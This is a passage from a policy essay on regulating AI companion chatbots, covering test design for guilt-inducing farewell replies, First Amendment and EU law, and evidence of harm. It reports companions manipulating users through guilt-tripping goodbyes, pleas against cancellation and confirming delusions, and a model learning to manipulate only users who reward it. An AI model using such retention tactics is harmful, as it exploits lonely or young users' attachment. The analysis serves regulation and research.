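No statute sets an acceptable failure rate. New York's phrase "at any point" suggests zero, which no company using a language model can guarantee. Under that standard, companies would make characters so bland that they could hardly break the rule, or they would exclude minors. Some legislators might accept that result, but they should then vote openly for a ban.

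At the other extreme, a limit of 10% would be far too lenient. An app could comply and still make a teenager who says goodnight every evening feel guilty about 36 times a year. With a 3% limit, it could still do so about 11 times a year, and an app with a million farewells a day could send 30,000 guilt-inducing replies daily.

A limit of around 1% seems reasonable for guilt at farewells. The exact number is a judgement, but Flourish's result suggests that a company can get close to zero if it tries, and the limit leaves room for occasional accidents. A company should be in breach only if the lower end of the interval is above the limit, so that it isn't punished for bad luck in the sample.

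The permitted rate of violations should depend on the severity of the behaviour. One confirmed reply encouraging a child to commit suicide should be enough to open an investigation. For excessive praise, where reasonable people disagree about individual replies, the regulator might tolerate a rate of several per cent and concentrate on apps that are much worse than others. If a company instructs a character to make users feel guilty, that should be a breach even if the model rarely does so.

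If each of the 12 replies counted as a separate violation in New York, the maximum penalty for the test alone would be $300,000. California's penalties depend on the number of affected children, and a scripted user isn't a child, so the test would mainly be evidence that the company's measures were inadequate. Prosecutors would need the company's records to find out how many real children received such replies.

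### Role-play, long conversations and updates

A companion chatbot can have a low overall rate of guilt-inducing replies even if one of its characters gives them often. If the 400 farewells are divided evenly among ten characters and all 12 guilt-inducing replies come from one of them, that character's rate is 30% and the others' is zero. The overall rate of 3% is then of little use to a parent, and the company should fix or remove that character.

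Replies from the same character also tend to resemble each other, so 400 farewells from ten characters contain less information than 400 farewells that each come from a different character. With a correlation of even 0.05 between replies from the same character, the sample contains only as much information as about 136 independent farewells, and the interval widens to roughly 1.2% to 7.4%. Testing 100 characters four times each is therefore better than testing ten characters forty times each. For an app with only one character, like Replika, the regulator can vary the settings and the user's history instead.

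Role-play requests need a separate test. An adult who asks for a jealous girlfriend and gets one has no grounds for complaint, so mixing these conversations with ordinary ones would make the app look worse than it is. The scripted user should ask for the jealous character, play along, and then step out of the story by saying, "I'm serious, I have to sleep now." The test should score only the app's reply to that message. For minors, the request may not be an excuse, since California's rule against simulating romantic interest in a child makes no exception for children who ask for it.

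Short test scripts will miss behavior that develops over time. Safeguards can weaken in long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged after Adam Raine's death, and a companion that has stored details of a user's divorce has more personal information to use than one that has exchanged only four messages with the user. A regulator could hold daily conversations from forty accounts for a month and compare the last farewell exchanges with the first. This takes longer but needn't cost much, because software can write most of the users' messages.

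The scripted users also need different personalities, because the 2024 experiment on user feedback showed that a model can learn to manipulate only the users who reward it. Some should mention having no friends, some should hesitate before leaving, and some should give in when the character pleads.

Companies may also detect the test accounts, as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests. The best check is to compare the test results with real conversations. A regulator could require the company to run the same classifier on a random sample of real farewells, on its own servers, and report only the totals. If real users get guilt-inducing replies in 9% of farewells and scripted users in 3%, either the scripts are unrealistic or the company is treating test accounts differently.

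A model update can make earlier test results out of date by changing how the characters say goodbye. California requires a new risk assessment after a substantial modification, but a company can also change a persona by editing a paragraph of instructions. The law should require companies to rerun a standard farewell test after each change to the model or the character's instructions and keep the results. The regulator should also make unannounced checks with scripts the company hasn't seen.

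A company that fails a test will say that its next version has solved the problem. If guilt-inducing replies fall from 12 in 400 to 4 in 400, the regulator should ask for a bigger test before closing the case, because chance alone could produce a gap of that size about one time in twenty even if the two versions behaved the same.

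## Free speech limits on persona rules

The New York Assembly passed its second AI companion law unanimously, but a court could still strike down parts of it under the First Amendment, which limits how far governments in the US can restrict speech. A companion produces little besides words, and how strict the limit is depends on how judges classify those words.

A judge could treat an AI companion's words as ordinary expression, like dialogue in a novel. A rule that restricts such expression because of its content faces strict scrutiny, which means the government must prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Commercial speech, which proposes a transaction, gets less protection, and none if it is misleading. A judge could also decide that the state is regulating a product's conduct, as it does with car brakes. If a rule about conduct also burdens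 speech, it faces intermediate scrutiny and survives if it serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

The same companion can fall into all three categories. When it comforts a user about her sister's wedding, its speech is noncommercial because it isn't proposing a transaction. Her paid subscription doesn't change that, just as selling a novel doesn't make its text commercial speech. "Buy me the red dress for 300 gems" is commercial speech. A default setting that sends notifications at 2 a.m. is closer to conduct.

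"Please don't cancel, I'd be lost without you" is harder to classify because it is a sales pitch in a fictional character's voice. The company would argue that a court can't separate the pitch from the story. In 1989, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a company that sold kitchenware at parties in student dormitories and mixed its pitch with lessons in home economics. The Court held that the lessons didn't make the pitch fully protected speech, because the company could have sold the kitchenware without them. A companion company can likewise process a cancellation without involving the character.

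### Central Hudson and the tobacco cases

The main test for commercial speech comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). To save energy, New York had banned electric utilities from advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The Supreme Court asked four questions:

1. Does the speech concern a lawful activity, and is it free of misleading claims? If not, the government can ban it.
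2. Is the government's interest substantial?
3. Does the rule directly advance that interest?
4. Does the rule restrict no more speech than necessary? (Since the dormitory case, a reasonable fit has been enough.)

New York's ban failed at the fourth step because it also covered advertisements for efficient devices that would not have increased electricity use.

In *Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly* (2001), the Supreme Court applied the test to Massachusetts' limits on marketing cigars and smokeless tobacco, since federal law overrode the state's limits on cigarette advertising. The state had banned outdoor advertisements within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The Court accepted the state's evidence that advertising affects underage demand, but struck down the ban because it covered about 90% of Boston and other cities and left companies too few ways to reach adults. The Court also struck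 down a rule that kept advertisements inside shops at least five feet off the floor, because some children are taller than that and shorter children can still see the advertisements by looking up.

The Court upheld Massachusetts' ban on self-service tobacco displays, which required shops to keep tobacco where customers had to ask for it. It treated the ban as a rule about selling that only slightly affected communication. The nearest equivalents for AI companions are rules about payment screens and cancel buttons.

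*Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. United States* (2012) was a challenge to the 2009 federal tobacco law. The appeals court upheld the large health warnings, the requirement that companies get FDA approval before claiming a product is less risky, and the bans on free samples, brand sponsorship and branded merchandise. It struck down a rule limiting most advertisements to black text on a white background, because many colours and pictures have no special appeal to children. It also struck down the ban on loyalty rewards, such as gifts for repeat purchases.

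These decisions favour narrow rules. A state could probably require evidence before a company calls its companion therapeutic, but not ban attractive avatars from all companion advertising. The government's loss on loyalty rewards suggests that a ban on Replika's or Paradot's relationship levels for adults could also fail. The government had an easier case with tobacco, because it could rely on decades of evidence about disease and on existing bans on sales to minors.

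### Violent video games

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down a California law that banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The majority gave the games the same protection as books and films because the games told stories, and it did not accept that interactivity justified less protection.

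California therefore had to satisfy strict scrutiny. It admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to minors, and argued that it should not have to. Its studies mostly found correlations, and the effects were small. One of the state's main researchers had found similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons. The majority asked why California had restricted games but not cartoons, and why it let a parent or aunt buy a child a supposedly dangerous game.

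Two justices in the majority would have struck the law down on the narrower ground that it did not define the prohibited violence clearly enough. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer listed well over a hundred studies and argued that judges should defer to legislators on disputed science.

The randomised experiments on companions are better evidence than the studies California relied on in *Brown*, but staying for another 80 seconds is not the kind of harm the majority had in mind. If *Brown* governs companion dialogue, a state defending a rule on warmth towards teenagers would also have to rely mostly on trials of adults.

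### What the Garcia ruling decided

Character Technologies and Google relied on cases like *Brown* when they asked Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, to dismiss Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death. Conway's order of 21 May 2025 has become the most cited American ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech, although it didn't decide the question.

Conway held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of her young male customers. But she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". According to Courthouse News, she faulted the defendants for naming other protected media without explaining how a chatbot resembled them. She treated the app as a product only so far as the claims arose from its defects, such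 as missing age checks, and not from its ideas or expressions. She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Conway had refused to end the case early, and the company could have raised its First Amendment defence again once both sides had gathered evidence. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project overstated the ruling when they said it decided that the First Amendment does not apply, on the grounds that the output lacks the human intention that expression requires.

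In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies remove and rank posts. The Court sent both cases back without deciding whether the laws were valid, but the majority wrote that compiling and ordering other people's posts can be expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, but wondered whether this would still be true if a company left the choices to an AI model.

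In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman (2025) argues that Conway is plainly wrong to doubt that words strung together are speech, and that the question is who is speaking. He also rejects the distinction between an app's defects and its expression because, he says, nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app does. He faults Conway for ignoring *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive and wrote that free speech protections "do not disappear simply because expression is impactful".

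The company asked for permission to appeal immediately. BASIS Independent's *Week 2.5* (2026), a student's guide to the court file, reports that Conway refused because an appeal would not have brought the case much closer to ending. Garcia challenged design features as well as words, so the parties would still have had to argue about which level of scrutiny applied. They settled in January 2026, and no appeals court reviewed the order.

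Other cases haven't settled the question. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) reported in July that courts had given no definitive guidance. In October, the widow of a man killed at Florida State University was contesting OpenAI's free speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls this the first chatbot harm case by a state. The company's bankruptcy may prevent a useful ruling.

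Courts will probably conclude that the First Amendment covers most companion conversation. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticises Conway's order. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free speech group FIRE, warns that without that protection governments would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems tell people. A state could order a chatbot not to discuss abortion or criticise the governor. Users' right to receive information is a good reason to prevent that, even if the model has no intentions.

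But that argument protects users' access to ideas better than it protects a sales tactic. A company that claims an author's rights also has to say that it chose how its characters talk, but in a manipulation case it would rather say that nobody wrote the offending sentence. Goldman suspects that Character Technologies relied on its users' rights partly to avoid saying whether it was the publisher.

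### Feeds, warnings and age checks

No court appears to have ruled on a companion chatbot law yet, and no company or trade group appears to have challenged one. New York's second law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a suit could come soon, and the federal government might support it. The Justice Department sided with xAI when the company challenged Colorado's general AI law on free speech grounds, according to Frieth's *Judge Halts Colorado AI Law After First Amendment Challenge*. For now, the best guide is the litigation over social media, much of it brought by NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies.

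States have done fairly well suing individual companies under general consumer law. In February 2026 a Kentucky judge let the state's case against TikTok proceed, reasoning that the First Amendment protects editorial judgment but not "false or misleading commercial speech" (WKMS, 2026). A Minnesota court also rejected TikTok's free speech defence in full, according to the state Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok*, 2026).

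Laws that prescribe design in advance have often failed in court. Arkansas prohibited platforms from using features they know can cause certain harms, and a judge blocked the law in December 2025 because it covered too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025)). Another Arkansas law made platforms strictly liable for practices that cause addictive behaviour in minors. Mealey's *Judge Preliminarily Enjoins Enforcement Of Ark. Minors’ Social Media Access Law* (2026) reports that a judge found those provisions probably too vague to be valid. Rules against "excessive praise" or "emotional dependence" could also be challenged as too vague.

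The contrast is partly procedural. The courts in the TikTok cases assumed the states' allegations were true, whereas a judge deciding whether to block a new law considers who will probably win. TikTok could still win against Kentucky and Minnesota based on the evidence.

Virginia set a default limit of an hour a day on social media for under-16s, which parents could change. A federal judge blocked the law in early 2026, accepting that the state has a legitimate interest in protecting children but not that this justified the burden on speech (DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026)). The case is a close precedent for California's limit of an hour per session for children's companions, but California can reply that limiting how long teenagers talk to software doesn't cut them off from other people's speech.

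In September 2025 a federal appeals court also sided largely with California, letting it enforce most of its law on "addictive" feeds for minors but blocking a rule that hid the number of "likes" from them. The court reasoned partly that an algorithm that simply follows users' behaviour may not express anything, a possibility *Moody* had left open. A companion trained to say whatever keeps people talking is somewhat like such a feed, but it produces its own sentences instead of sorting other people's posts.

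Mandatory warnings are vulnerable when the science is disputed. Governments can generally require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts, such as "you are talking to an AI". But in November 2025 a judge blocked Colorado's requirement that platforms tell minors about the health effects of social media (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). NetChoice has since challenged warning laws in Minnesota, California and New York. In the New York suit, filed on 13 November 2026, it objects to displaying messages scripted by the state (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026). A mandatory notice that AI companions cause loneliness would face the same challenge.

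The leading case on age checks is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites under intermediate scrutiny, because minors have no right to see that material and the burden on adults was incidental. This reasoning extends easily to companions that offer explicit role-play, but it is harder to apply to every chatbot that expresses emotion, because teenagers presumably have a right to hear statements like "I'm so happy for you".

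Lower courts disagree about how far to extend *Paxton*. In December 2025 a judge blocked a Texas law requiring age checks before people download apps, finding that it restricted speech based on content (JURIST, *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law*, 2025), and Texas appealed. But in June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, blame the Ohio ruling on moral panic and the *Paxton* precedent. The Supreme Court has also let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent while the litigation continues.

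### Ranking the rules by risk

| Type of rule | How courts would probably treat it | Risk of losing in court |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on false claims to be human, a therapist or a proven treatment | Misleading commercial speech | Low |
| Clear prices and a working cancel button | Conduct of a business | Low |
| Ban on emotional pleas during cancellation | Commercial speech | Low to moderate |
| Ban on sexual role-play with minors | Material the state can keep from minors, if explicit enough | Low to moderate |
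| Limits on notifications, memory or time for minors | Design with some burden on speech | Moderate |
| Ban on opinions, praise or warmth towards minors | Protected expression | High |
| Ban on expressing emotion to adults | Protected expression | Very high |

False claims are the safest to regulate because the state usually needs to argue only the first step of *Central Hudson*. But falsity alone doesn't remove First Amendment protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, but left room to punish lies told for money or other gain. A companion that denies being software to a paying user who sincerely asks is close to lying for gain, while the Oscar Wilde character is closer to an actor. Connecticut and Washington would therefore find it easier to defend their bans on claiming to be human if they exempted role-play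 that the user has requested.

A rule on **sales and cancellation tactics** is safest from a free speech challenge when it governs a button or the order of screens. Forbidding a character to beg while the user is trying to cancel restricts words, but only at one moment in a transaction, and the character can still express sadness at any other time. Pleas at bedtime are riskier to regulate because no money changes hands and a court might treat them as merely part of a story. A rule that the companion must stop when the user asks to stop, as in China's draft, would be easier to defend because it applies regardless of what the character would have said.

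**Rules for minors** vary the most in how vulnerable they are to a free speech challenge. States have been able to restrict sales of sexual material to minors since *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), but in *Brown* the Court refused to let them create new categories of speech unsuitable for children. New York's rule against personal opinions looks especially weak, since it would stop a homework helper from praising a novel and bears little relation to suicide or isolation. California's rule against presenting purchases as necessary to a relationship regulates something much closer to commercial speech.

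New York's age rule makes the law's free speech problem worse, because the ban on chatbots expressing emotion also applies to adults who refuse an age check. A judge would ask whether New York could protect teenagers without making adults prove their age to hear a chatbot say it missed them.

### A ban on affection for adults

Suppose a state went further and prohibited companions from telling any adult "I love you".

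Opponents would first point out that the ban depends entirely on what the words mean. A companion could tell a user that it feels nothing, but not that it adores him. Adults pay to hear declarations of love in films and songs, and most companion users know that theirs come from software. Barthold (2026, *AI and the First Amendment*) argues that treating AI output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what AI may say. The state would also have to prove harm, and in the largest trial a warm persona made no measurable difference to adults' emotional health. The state would struggle to argue that people like the words too much, since the Supreme Court has held that a state can't suppress speech for being persuasive.

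The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* makes it harder for states to avoid First Amendment scrutiny by calling speech conduct. The Court sided with a therapist who had challenged Colorado's ban on talk therapy meant to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado had defended the law as a regulation of treatment. NetChoice (2026) quotes the decision in its case against Minnesota's warning labels.

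The best argument for the ban is that "I love you" from a companion doesn't express anybody's love. A novelist who writes those words has something to convey, and the therapist in *Chiles* held the views she wanted to share. A company may have trained its model to say "I love you" because it improves retention, without any employee choosing the words. On this account the sentence is a feature of the product, like a slot machine's flashing lights, and it also misstates what the product is. Users could still read about love or discuss it with the chatbot. The state would only be stopping companies from having software profess love to their customers.

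That argument is strong against an undisclosed retention tactic, but not against a whole category of dialogue. Many companies choose to offer affectionate characters and many users choose them, which looks like ordinary fiction written for an audience. A flat ban would probably fail. A state would have better prospects with a rule that requires a character to answer honestly when an adult steps out of the story and forbids it from claiming to need the user's money.

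### Proportionality in Europe

European courts also protect commercial expression, but they do not sort it into categories with such different levels of protection. Under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, lawmakers can limit expression if the limit has a basis in law, respects the essence of the right and is proportionate. A measure is proportionate if it can achieve a legitimate aim, no milder measure would work as well, and its burden is not excessive. Companies can also invoke their freedom to conduct a business.

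In *Philip Morris Brands* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a ban on packet labelling that suggests a tobacco product is less harmful than others or has natural properties, even if the statement is accurate. The Court gave more weight to protecting health than to companies' interest in making such claims. Under *Central Hudson*, by contrast, an American government would have had to show that an accurate statement was misleading or else justify suppressing it.

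EU lawmakers can also take precautions before scientists agree on how large a risk is. They could probably defend the KIDS Act's limits on simulated relationships with evidence that would have been too weak in *Brown*. A ban on companions showing affection to adults would still be hard to justify, because the Digital Fairness Act's off switch is a milder measure and lets people who want an affectionate companion keep one.

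## How much evidence of harm each kind of rule needs

Free speech law can require far more proof of harm than consumer law, so the same study may be enough to support one rule but too weak to support another. The table lists six legal tests, roughly in order of the proof they require, and applies them to two practices. One is a guilt-inducing reply to a goodbye, such as "I exist solely for you". The other is a persona trained to seek closeness, like the warm versions of Llama in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues.

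| Test | What the evidence must show | Guilt-inducing goodbye | Persona trained to seek closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claim (US deception law) | Users are likely to be misled about something that matters to them | Adults and minors: only if the reply says something false | Adults: some evidence. Minors: untested |
| Likely distortion of choice (EU consumer law) | A decision is likely to change | Adults: met. Minors: plausible but untested | Adults: partly met. Minors: untested |
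| Likely substantial injury (US unfairness law) | Loss of money, health or safety is likely | Adults: not met, except perhaps during a cancellation. Minors: untested | Adults: not met. Minors: untested |
| Significant harm (EU AI Act) | Significant harm is at least reasonably likely | Adults: not met. Minors: untested | Adults: not met. Minors: untested |
| Real harm (US commercial speech test) | The harm is real and the rule would materially reduce it | Adults: arguably met during a cancellation. Minors: untested | Rarely applies, because most of the dialogue sells nothing |
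| Direct causal link (US strict scrutiny) | The speech causes serious harm | Adults and minors: not met | Adults and minors: not met |

"Untested" means that no published experiment has tested the practice on minors. An authority can still argue that teenagers probably respond at least as strongly as adults. The first four tests allow that inference because they are based on what is likely, but strict scrutiny leaves very little room for it.

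### The guilt-inducing goodbye

For adults, the evidence fits EU consumer law best. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the reply kept people in the chat for an average of 42 seconds, compared with 16 after a neutral farewell. The reply therefore changed a transactional decision, if choosing to keep chatting counts as one. The authority would still have to show undue influence, and the study is weaker evidence of that because guilt did not explain why people stayed.

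An extra 26 seconds of a user's time is unlikely to be enough harm to make a practice unfair under US law. The FTC wrote in its 1980 letter on unfairness that it "is not concerned with trivial or merely speculative harms". The lost time is arguably trivial, and any lost sleep is speculative until somebody measures it. Under the letter, "unwarranted health and safety risks" can also make a practice unfair, so the FTC might be able to rely on good evidence of a risk before it can count injuries. A plea during a cancellation is easier to challenge, because it can cost users a subscription fee.

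The commercial speech test may be easier to meet than the unfairness test. The government has to show that the harm is real, but it can be fairly mild. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Florida's ban on accountants soliciting clients in person because the state had only suppositions about fraud and pressure. Two years later, in *Florida Bar v. Went For It*, the Court upheld a rule that made lawyers wait 30 days before writing to accident victims. The Bar had produced a study, with statistics and anecdotes, indicating that the public saw such letters as an intrusion.

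A state that banned guilt-inducing pleas during cancellation could offer evidence at least as good as the Bar's. Adults in the farewell study's last experiment rated such a plea as more manipulative than a neutral reply. The state could also show that its rule would probably work, since people leave sooner when the companion simply says goodbye. It should still repeat the experiment with real subscribers trying to cancel, because the study's participants were ending a chat and had no money at stake.

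If a court treated an AI companion's plea at bedtime as part of a story, the state would need proof that such pleas directly cause serious harm. Nobody has that proof for either age group.

### The persona trained to seek closeness

The British trial provides some evidence that a warm persona misleads people. After a month, participants who had talked to the warm versions rated their agreement that AI is actually conscious and has feelings about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who had talked to the cold ones. Most participants still did not believe it. The FTC could cite this result against a character that claims to have feelings, but it would also have to show that the belief affects what people buy or do.

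The evidence on choice is mixed. The warm versions increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future. But when Kirk and colleagues gave participants an actual choice, whether to spend extra time on a goodbye, the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly overall. The engagement tests that companies already run would be better evidence because they record what users do.

For adults, the evidence does not come close to meeting any of the tests that require harm. The trial found no effect on emotional health, and people felt about 2.5 points better straight after talking to a warm version than a cold one, although this advantage shrank over the month. Some participants showed signs of dependency, which an authority could cite, but the trial did not show that their lives had got worse.

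Boine's doctoral thesis on EU law, *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (2025), argues that the AI Act's ban misses many manipulative practices because it rests on flawed assumptions about human rationality and free will. For example, a persona trained to seek closeness can change what people want without causing the significant harm that the ban requires.

Strict scrutiny creates a particular problem for rules about minors. Calvert, Bunker and Bissell argue that the majority in *Brown*, the violent video games case, set the bar for social science "exceedingly high", and perhaps too high. A state could fail to prove a direct causal link even if the harm were real, because harmful experiments on teenagers would be unethical.

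### Why average effects can mislead

A trial can find no average effect even if some people are seriously harmed. In the British trial, the margin of error for emotional health was 0.05 standard deviations either way. Suppose the warm persona made 2% of people worse by two standard deviations, a severe decline, and had no effect on anyone else. The average would fall by only 0.04, which is within the margin of error, so the researchers would probably report no effect.

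Benefits and harms can also cancel out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, concludes that companions' impact seems to depend on the user, the design and the pattern of use. The three-week Replika trial, which found no average effect on social health, provides weak evidence of this. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, participants who wanted more social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a larger effect on their dealings with other people. The people who played word games showed no such pattern.

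Rare harms are even harder to detect. Suppose that a persona severely harms one user in 1,000. A trial that exposes 1,000 people to it has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of including no case. Researchers would need to expose about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Yet an app with ten million users would produce about 10,000 cases.

One case would not be strong evidence of harm either, because some people have a crisis whether or not they use a companion. If one person in 1,000 would have had a similar crisis anyway, and exposure added one more, researchers would have to distinguish a rate of two in 1,000 from one in 1,000. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, they would need about 23,500 people in each group, while the British trial had 2,028 in total.

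Reports of severe harm can't fill this gap, because they don't show how common such harm is. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts that affected people and their relatives submitted to a support group, the Human Line Project. Many described delusions that the chatbot had seemed to confirm, often during intensive use. The accounts are useful for deciding what researchers should look for. But everyone who submitted one already believed that a chatbot had done harm, and nobody knows the size of the user population they came from.

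In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For instance, Claude might confirm a user's belief that somebody was persecuting them. The severe forms occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, while about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Claude is a general assistant, so the rates may be higher or lower on companion apps. The researchers usually couldn't see what users did afterwards, so they measured potential rather than actual harm.

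They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A company that monitored only ratings could therefore count some of these conversations among its best.

### Studies that could find a rare harm

The most direct approach is to link company logs to health records. The logs would show which persona someone talked to, for how long, and how it responded when they said goodbye. The health records would show whether they later needed emergency care. Countries with national health registers, such as Denmark and Finland, are well placed to do this. An independent body could hold the key that matches the two datasets, so that neither the company nor the hospital sees the other's data.

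Without logs, researchers have to use other data. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), the paper behind Aalto University's findings on Replika, identified 3,451 active users by searching Reddit for phrases such as "my Replika". It then compared their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. That first post may come months after a user installed the app, whereas Replika's maker knows the exact day of installation.

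Logs also include people who quit, perhaps because the app was bad for them. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 439 Character.AI users again after about a year, and 108 had stopped using the app. They could not find out how many of the 743 people who didn't take the follow-up survey had also stopped.

A staggered feature change can separate a persona's effect from the reasons people chose it, which even perfect logs can't do. The company removes a feature, such as pleading with users who say goodbye, for randomly chosen groups of users on different dates, and researchers compare the groups. Meta and Chai already run tests like this to measure engagement. Because the change takes a tactic away, an ethics board could reasonably approve it for teenagers.

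Deaths would be too rare for most of these comparisons. At the US rate of roughly 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 1,400 of an app's ten million users would die by suicide each year even if its characters had no effect. If the company removed a feature for half of its users for a year, researchers could reliably detect a difference in suicides between the two groups only if it were about 16% or more. They should also count more common events, such as emergency visits for self-harm.

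New York's restrictions on personas for minors start in January 2027, and most of California's start in July. If companies don't apply New York's rules nationwide, and no court blocks them, researchers will be able to compare teenagers in the two states during the six months in between. They should start collecting data now, because the comparison would be much weaker without a baseline.

For the rarest outcomes, a case-control study is cheaper. Researchers might find 500 teenagers who went to hospital after harming themselves and 500 similar teenagers who did not, then compare their earlier use of companions. If 16% of the hospital group and 10% of the others had been heavy users, a study of this size would probably detect the difference. This design helped to link smoking to lung cancer. Its weakness here is that teenagers may turn to a companion because they are already distressed. Including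 only companion users would help, as would checking the logs to see whether the characters were more manipulative in the chats of those who came to harm.

*Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) reports that European law prevents researchers from collecting the evidence that regulators need, because it would classify a chatbot as a medical device if they studied its harms in a clinical setting. If this is right, an exemption for research would be an obvious reform.

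### Acting early or waiting

Goutbeek argues for acting early. Many harms occur in private conversations that regulators cannot see, and the paper warns that commercial pressure could make companions worse, as it did social media. A company's incentives are easier to change before its revenue depends on them.

Companies hold most of the data, so waiting for proof of harm before regulating rewards them for not looking for it. If the harm is real, delay also means more people are hurt. In an app with ten million users, if one user in 1,000 came to severe harm each year, every year of waiting would mean another 10,000 cases. And restricting some tactics, such as pleading with users who say goodbye, would sacrifice almost nothing of value.

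*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues for restraint. Ambrose observes that "every wave of new technology triggers a legislative reflex" to protect children, and warns that the nearly 100 state bills on chatbots could produce a patchwork of rules that is hard to comply with and protects few children. Strict rules could also deprive lonely users of a source of comfort.

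Past fears of this kind give the argument some weight. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2011) describes a series of panics about media and children in which scientific "proof" merged with moralising. Rules adopted in a panic can also last. American comic book publishers adopted a strict code in 1954, after Senate hearings on whether comics caused delinquency, and the last of them abandoned it only in 2011.

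Past panics are a reason to check the evidence, but they don't show that companions are safe. The fear that cigarette advertising encouraged children to smoke, for example, was probably right. Companions also differ from comic books because they can respond when a child tries to stop using them. Ambrose accepts that child suicides and other recent events establish a need for effective rules, and recommends safeguards for conversations about suicide and more money for research.

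Whether a regulator should wait for more evidence depends on what the rule would take away from users. Suppose the regulator thinks there is only a 5% chance that a practice severely harms one user in 1,000. With ten million users, the expected number of people severely harmed is still 500. If the practice is guilt-tripping users who say goodbye, that is enough to justify a ban, because users would lose so little.

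Deciding whether to ban a warm manner is much harder. A ban might deprive millions of people of the brief relief from loneliness seen in the Harvard experiments, to prevent a harm that probably doesn't exist. If the chance of harm were 50%, a ban would look much more reasonable, so better evidence could change the decision. Waiting for proof therefore makes sense for warmth, as long as somebody is collecting it, but makes little sense for guilt-tripping.

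### Rules that can be undone

A temporary rule expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This largely answers the objection that bad rules are hard to repeal, and it protects people in the meantime. A company could defeat the rule by withholding data until it expires. The legislature could prevent this by starting the countdown to expiry only once the company has supplied the data researchers need.

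Legislators might also renew the rule out of habit. The law could make that harder by naming the result that would end the rule. For example, a limit on companions' warmth towards teenagers might lapse if a large staggered comparison found no difference in emergency visits or school attendance. Supporters and opponents would have to agree on this test before either side knew whom the result favoured.

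Compulsory data access is easier to justify than a temporary rule because it doesn't change the companion, so nobody loses comfort. It also addresses the strongest argument for acting early, which is that companies hold the data. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms, but few companion apps are big enough to be covered. The main risk is to privacy, which regulators can limit by letting researchers take away only totals. Sharma and colleagues' study suggests that this is practical, since an automated tool did most of the reading.

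Goutbeek also proposes independent assessments of companions, modelled on Euro NCAP, the programme that crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. An assessor could report how often each app's characters plead with users who are leaving, without having to prove that the pleading harms anyone. Ratings are easy to withdraw if they turn out to measure the wrong thing, but they might do little for users already attached to a companion.

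Rules on data access and ratings can end without upsetting users, but a temporary rule on personas may be harder to undo. *Disrupted Companionship* compiled 30 cases in which a company altered or removed a companion, half of them for safety or regulatory reasons. It analysed Reddit posts around 19 of these changes, using forums on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends. After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety immediately rose by about 10%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 11%, but the margin of error included zero.

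The rise in loneliness was much larger when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old version. These figures come from two weeks of public forum posts, not diagnoses, and the researchers mostly chose changes that users had complained about. Smaller changes may well draw little reaction. But a legislature that made every companion colder for two years and then reversed the rule could upset attached users twice.

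Stopping companions from pleading with users who say goodbye should carry little of this risk, because the character and its memories stay the same. A temporary limit on how warm companions can be is riskier, so it should apply to new accounts first. Existing users would keep the companion they know, and researchers could compare people who joined just before the rule took effect with people who joined just after.
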